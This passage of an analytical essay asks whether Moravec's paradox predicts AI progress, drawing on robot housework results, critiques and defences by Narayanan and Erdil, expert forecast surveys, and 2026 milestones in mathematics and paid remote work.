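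The laundry results don't refute him. Memo learned from people wearing or using special recording equipment, not from ordinary video, and folding is a forgiving test of touch, since a fold can get full marks with a sleeve an inch out of place. Unlocking a door requires more precision, and robots have done worse on tasks of that kind. Rivière and Denain describe a Physical Intelligence robot that could unlock a door but took about five times as long as a person. The company's success rate averaged about 52% across a set of similarly difficult tasks.

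Still, robots can do fine work in some settings. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, with 99% reliability and at human speed. But a factory can present the same connector in the same place all day, while the objects in a home vary and move around. Brooks's argument is therefore strongest for precise work on unfamiliar objects, which includes many everyday tasks, such as doing up a child's buttons.

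### Sprinting and the rest of the wash

At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University argued in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that laundry is a better test of robot intelligence. A running track is predictable, while a basket of washing is different every time. Running is physically demanding, but it leaves the robot much less to work out than laundry does, so "movement" is too broad a category for describing what is hard for robots.

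Fung suggested asking whether a robot can deal with an unfamiliar object, whether it can notice and correct its mistakes, and how long it can work before someone has to step in. For folding, Memo now does well on all three. It folded clothes it had never seen, picked up garments that had fallen on the floor, and needed very little human control during its weeks with the families.

He also wrote that no robot could reliably do all the laundry, from carrying the basket to the machine to hanging, folding and ironing. This still seems true in homes. Memo folds clothes and sorts them into piles, but the families had to wash and dry them. Robots may do the whole job sooner in hotels. A month after Fung's article, the Chinese company Ace Robotics presented a system for a complete hotel laundry cycle, beginning with collecting the baskets, according to البيان's *روبوت ينجز مهمة الغسيل في الفنادق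 بـ 18 ثانية* (2026). A hotel can arrange its laundry room around the robot, which few families would want to do.

### From one chore to most chores

Housework other than folding laundry is the strongest remaining evidence for premise 1. In February 2026, before the ACT-2 results, Rivière and Denain rated how close robots were to doing six household chores without human control.

| Chore | Rating, February 2026 | What was missing |
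|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Success at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that could do the dishes, the storing and the wiping |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Accurate pouring, and tests on new plants |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Removing the bag from its bin and closing it |
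| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Whole recipes, and learning new ones |

Robots have become better at laundry since then, but they are still unreliable at tidying. In September the humanoid maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where it succeeded at 56% of tasks, according to *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026). It made the bed 67% of the time and tidied away toys 40% of the time. Tidying toys is therefore a better example than laundry of something a child can do but robots often fail at.

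How soon robots can do other chores depends largely on whether the method that worked for laundry carries over, and there is some reason to think it will. Sunday is teaching the same pretrained model to vacuum, tidy toys, fasten zips and make coffee. It also gave each of four copies of the model one demonstration of a different folding technique, and all four could then use the technique on a garment that was new to them. If one demonstration were enough for a new chore, robots might learn the rest of the housework quickly.

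But those four demonstrations were all of folding, which the model's developers had concentrated on, and the company hasn't yet tested the other chores to the same standard. Folding also took a lot of work to get right. 周 reported that Memo's makers spent more than 4,400 hours testing it on over 2,000 garments before it went into people's homes. Similar work for each new chore would be expensive, but it wouldn't have to take long. Twenty robots running day and night could complete 4,400 hours of tests in less than ten days, and finding and fixing the faults would take most of the time.

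Mistakes also matter more in some chores than in laundry. If a robot fails to fold one shirt, the other 14 are still folded. A meal with 15 steps, each with the same 99.1% chance of success, would also go wrong about one time in eight, but a single mistake could ruin the whole meal. Rivière and Denain note that a cook often can't go back and correct an error, because the food keeps cooking, and that the worst failures are dangerous. A robot would need to be considerably more reliable at cooking than at folding laundry before a family could leave it unsupervised.

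## Does the paradox predict what AI will learn next?

Premise 2 of the reassurance is that what is hard for machines now will stay hard for a long time. Many people base this premise on the paradox, which they read as a forecast that AI will keep improving at whatever people find difficult while robots stay clumsy. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox can't forecast anything. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he complains that AI researchers repeat it as fact although nobody has tested it.

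### The missing tasks

A fair test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. The difficulty is in choosing the sample. Narayanan sorts tasks into four cells:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

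Programmers routinely solve tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, but few people write about them. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they make no progress. They do work on soccer, which is easy for people but hard for computers, because people show that it can be done. They also work on web search, which is hard for people but easy for computers, because it is so useful. The examples people remember are therefore tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

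Suppose each of the four cells holds 100 tasks. Then half of the tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, as are half of the tasks that are easy for people, so the correlation between human and AI difficulty is zero. If we leave out the tic-tac-toe cell (easy for both) and the stock-price cell (hard for both), every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. The correlation is now minus one, even though AI's abilities haven't changed.

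Narayanan has shown that the usual examples can't establish the pattern, but not that the pattern is an illusion, because nobody knows how many tasks belong in each cell. Moravec's own remark, about checkers and one-year-olds, was narrower than the slogan, so the difficulty of predicting stock prices doesn't count against it. The critique is stronger against the general rule, which a forecaster would need.

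Some studies that seem to confirm the paradox assume it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) ranks management and science among the American jobs most exposed to AI, and maintenance and construction among the least, but it builds the ranking on Moravec's paradox. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) puts roofers near the bottom of a similar index, but its model includes severe penalties for unpredictable physical work, and the paper acknowledges that the low scores of manual trades are not a discovery.

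Five years before Moravec's book, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called much the same idea a "myth". In a chapter on the field's history, Newell (1983) described the myth as the belief that higher reasoning is fairly easy to automate, while abilities that people share with animals, such as recognition, are very difficult. He traced it to a split among researchers between 1955 and 1965. One camp built systems, including early neural networks, out of continuous quantities and worked on recognising letters, speech and pictures. The other, which became known as AI, wrote programs that manipulated symbols and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. Each camp chose the tasks that best suited its tools.

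The history suggests that some tasks were hard for computers partly because most AI researchers were writing symbolic programs. When machines finally learned to recognise objects well, they used neural networks. But Newell offered no measurements against the myth, and academic fashion does not explain why Moravec's robot took five hours to cross a room.

### Was reasoning ever easy?

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. He accepts that abstract thought is recent, but doubts that a machine could learn it without the older abilities beneath it. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could work out how to stack blocks. These programs did well only where somebody had specified all the rules. On this view, reasoning in general was never easy for computers, even though chess was. Reasoning about a legal case or a patient takes common sense, which believers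 in the paradox themselves list among the things that are hard for machines.

Narayanan blames the paradox for two opposite mistakes. People who believe that reasoning is easy for computers generalise from chess to running a laboratory, a company or a government, and alarm policymakers with talk of a white-collar "bloodbath". People who believe that robotics is hard take false comfort in assuming that it can't advance much overnight. Narayanan replies that a breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow, though he admits that one in reasoning could too.

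### Erdil's defence

The most developed recent defence of the paradox comes from Ege Erdil, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), written while he was a researcher at Epoch AI. He starts by asking what evolution could have put into the brain:

- Brain: about 100 trillion connections × 1 byte each = 100 trillion bytes.
- Genome: about 3 billion base pairs of DNA, which is less than 1 billion bytes.

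The genome is over 100,000 times too small to store what an adult knows. It can only specify how to build a brain and how that brain should learn. Erdil also estimates that leading AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain and learn from far more data. He concludes that where people still do better, they must have better learning algorithms.

Evolution should have improved those algorithms most for skills that are old and that made a large difference to survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it gave an animal little advantage when the rest of its species was bad at it, and computers now exchange information much faster than people do.

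Erdil proposes identifying such skills by comparing an average person with the best, given the same training. Strong selection leaves people much alike, so the gap between the two should be small. One mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. People judge difficulty by this gap, so they think chess is harder than controlling their muscles.

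He therefore forecast that AI would automate the reasoning in mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, novel writing, music, digital art and much of the senior management work that can be done remotely. It would automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

Sprinting doesn't fit the gap test well. A robot beat Usain Bolt's record in 2026, when robots still couldn't reliably tidy up toys. The test suggests sprinting should be hard to automate, because running is ancient, must often have determined who escaped predators, and the fastest person alive is less than twice as fast as an ordinary fit adult. Strong motors may explain some of the mismatch, and Erdil does call the gap only one signal among many.

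### Vision, driving and Pinker's gardeners

Vision used to be the standard example of something machines couldn't do. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but Erdil notes that they couldn't pick out the cats in a photograph as well as a person can until the 2010s. Around 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, suddenly made machines much better at recognising objects. Narayanan observes that people then stopped citing vision as an example of the paradox. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but had to wait for graphics chips fast enough to use them. That delay fits Moravec's own view that a lack of computing power was holding machines back.

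Recognising an object turned out to be much easier for AI than locating it precisely. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg explained in the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet* that cameras still don't give a robot an accurate map of where everything is, and that a small error is enough to break a wine glass.

Still, vision is a bad precedent for premise 2, because past failure in the field was no guide to how much longer failure would last. A sceptic who predicted decades more of disappointing results would have been right in 1970, but in 2011, after more than 40 years of such results, the same prediction would have been wrong almost at once.

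Driving gives premise 2 more support. Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and according to Narayanan, people are only now noticing driverless cars, which are already much safer than human drivers. The delay is partly because driving leaves so little room for error. Goldberg points out that a warehouse can tolerate dropping 1% of its packages, while one small mistake in a car can kill a child. A physical skill can therefore take many years to get from a promising test to ordinary use. But driving can no longer be cited as proof that AI is far from human ability.

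In 1994, Steven Pinker used the paradox to forecast which jobs machines would threaten. He wrote that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members were in danger from the new machines, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come", as quoted in *The Ethics of Robotics* (2010). Gardeners and cooks did keep their jobs for decades. The record for receptionists is mixed, since software took over many of their phone calls, but a hotel in Nagasaki had to stop using its robot receptionists because they did the job badly. The warning about analysts and engineers was much too early, because they also kept their jobs for the next thirty years. Pinker may have been right about the order in which machines would threaten these jobs, but that order was not enough to predict when it would happen.

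Whether a whole job survives is an imprecise measure of what AI has learned, because a job can last long after AI has learned a good part of it. Goldberg, for example, expects a machine to mow the lawn while the gardener does the subtler work.

### When experts expected the laundry

Several surveys have asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do particular tasks, including folding laundry. AI Impacts ran the best-known ones, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers from the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports those of 2,778 researchers from the 2023 survey. The table gives the year by which respondents thought machines had an even chance of being able to do each task. The Putnam is a very hard mathematics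 competition for undergraduates.

| Survey | Folding laundry | Matching the best Putnam entrants | Proving theorems fit for top journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2021–22 | 2051 | 2066 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 2023 | By 2033 | By 2033 | 2045 |

The figures for 2016 and 2022 are medians that Scott Alexander collected in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2023 figures combine the answers differently, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 that had a similar result. The median respondent gave machines a 55% chance of folding laundry within ten years and a 5% chance of doing well in the Putnam, though only 16 people answered the first question and 27 the second.

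In 2016, experts expected robots to fold laundry about 45 years before AI proved publishable theorems, which is the opposite of what the paradox implies. Grace and colleagues found that the experts ordered jobs in the same way. They expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027 and surgeons by 2053, but not AI researchers for another 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which job would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics, perhaps because they overestimated the difficulty of their own work.

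The paradox would have served them better, though not perfectly. Sunday's robot, Memo, folded nearly everything in unfamiliar homes in July 2026, before the proof of a famous mathematical conjecture in November. Strictly speaking, robots still haven't passed the laundry milestone, because it requires folding as fast as an ordinary clothing-store employee and Memo takes over two minutes per garment.

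Experts' forecasts have since moved somewhat closer to the paradox. In the 2025 journal version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the later rounds with the 2016 one. The forecast dates were now later for truck drivers, shop workers and surgeons, and earlier for AI researchers.

None of these dates deserves much trust. In both 2016 and 2022 the experts expected AI to master laundry in about five years. Alexander suspects that many of them simply chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 experts expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did. That is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in robotics as much as forecasts of fast progress.

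### Mathematics and paid work in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In 2023, experts had expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a problem of this kind. However, the question they were asked ruled out human help, and Alpöge guided the approach for part of the proof.

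AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. At the time, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

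These results and progress in programming both fit Erdil's forecasts well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that its median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. No robot can do the whole job of a plumber or a surgeon. But Erdil was writing in December 2024, when chatbots could already program and robots were clearly struggling with physical work, so he could have guessed that programming would come first without a theory of evolution. Two years is also a short time to test the claim that plumbing will be automated late.

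The results fit Narayanan's view less well. He wrote that AI was still far from replacing human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research, and suggested that the obstacle might be a lack of verifiers, meaning quick and accurate ways to check an answer. The Riemann proof fits that suggestion, since Lean can check a proof automatically and nothing can do the same for a legal argument. But mathematics is scientific research, and finding a proof that people had failed to find for 167 years is a much more open-ended task than playing chess.

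The Remote Labor Index is a bigger problem for his view, because people judge the projects and no program can certify that a client will be happy. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests that AI can get much better at work that has no automatic verifier. The results don't rule out his doubts, however, because Claude fell short on more than half of the projects, and a freelancer with a written brief has a much better-defined task than someone running a company.

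He is right on one point. Until 2026, settling the Riemann hypothesis and predicting stock prices were both hard for people and for AI, and the paradox gave no way to tell which problem would be solved first.

### Why reasoning came first

Several explanations fit the order in which AI has learned things so far, and they have different implications for premise 2.

The best argument for the premise comes from evolution. If people move well because of learning algorithms that took hundreds of millions of years to refine, engineers may need a long time to match those algorithms. But Erdil thinks that enough data can make up for worse algorithms, so engineers may not have to match them.

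Training data may explain most of the pattern without evolution. The internet is full of text but holds almost no records of what a hand does and feels as it works. In 2025 Goldberg called the difference a "100,000-year data gap", roughly the time a person would need to read everything that an LLM trains on. In the earlier interview, Goldberg stressed the size of the problem. A sentence is one word after another from a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000, while the joints of a hand can all move at once. But that vocabulary allows about 10^86 strings of 20 words, and LLMs cope with those because they trained on so many examples. Companies can collect examples of movement too, which worked well for Sunday's folding robot.

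If data is the main obstacle, AI doesn't have to learn difficult skills one at a time. For *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), the roboticist Eric Jang filmed himself opening a bag of dates and counted about 14 skills in 36 seconds. Grasping alone had taken teams at Google two to three years. At that rate the other 13 would take 26 to 39 years, and Jang concluded that robots were a long way from matching people. This estimate treats each skill as a separate project, but a single model pretrained on many kinds of movement might learn several together.

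Narayanan favours quick automatic feedback as the explanation for AI's progress in reasoning, and it can apply to physical skills too. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately whether it won each one. A simulator can likewise score a robot's stride over and over, but cloth, food and human bodies bend in ways that are hard to simulate. This explanation predicts that AI will learn mathematics before law and running before cooking, which matches the record better than a simple contrast between thought and movement.

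Hardware can also be the obstacle. If a person can do a chore by controlling the robot remotely, the hardware is good enough and the AI is the problem. Jang recalls that a robot called PR2 could tidy a room under remote control in 2008, so for tidying, at least, the AI has long been the limitation. The same robot could not have opened his bag of dates, whoever was controlling it. Better hands take years to design and test, so hardware limits give premise 2 some support for delicate work.

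### What slow robots say about reasoning

All four explanations suggest that AI will master much mental work while robots are still clumsy. Clumsy robots are therefore to be expected whether AI that matches people at all mental work is close or distant.

Suppose general AI is either two or twenty years away, with equal probability. If the paradox holds, robots would very probably be clumsy today in either case, say with a 95% chance if the wait is two years and 99% if it is twenty. Seeing that robots are clumsy should then raise the probability of the longer wait only from 50% to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever clumsiness is very likely in both cases.

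Someone can accept all this and still expect general AI to be far away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that Erdil himself has publicly argued that advanced AI is decades away. But that view needs support other than AI's difficulty with physical tasks like laundry, unless general AI must by definition be able to do manual work.

Clumsy robots would be better evidence that general AI is far away if physical and mental abilities had to improve together, for example because both depended on the same world model, as LeCun suspects. But anyone who argues this has to stop using the paradox to predict what AI will learn next. They also have to explain how AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably put away toys.
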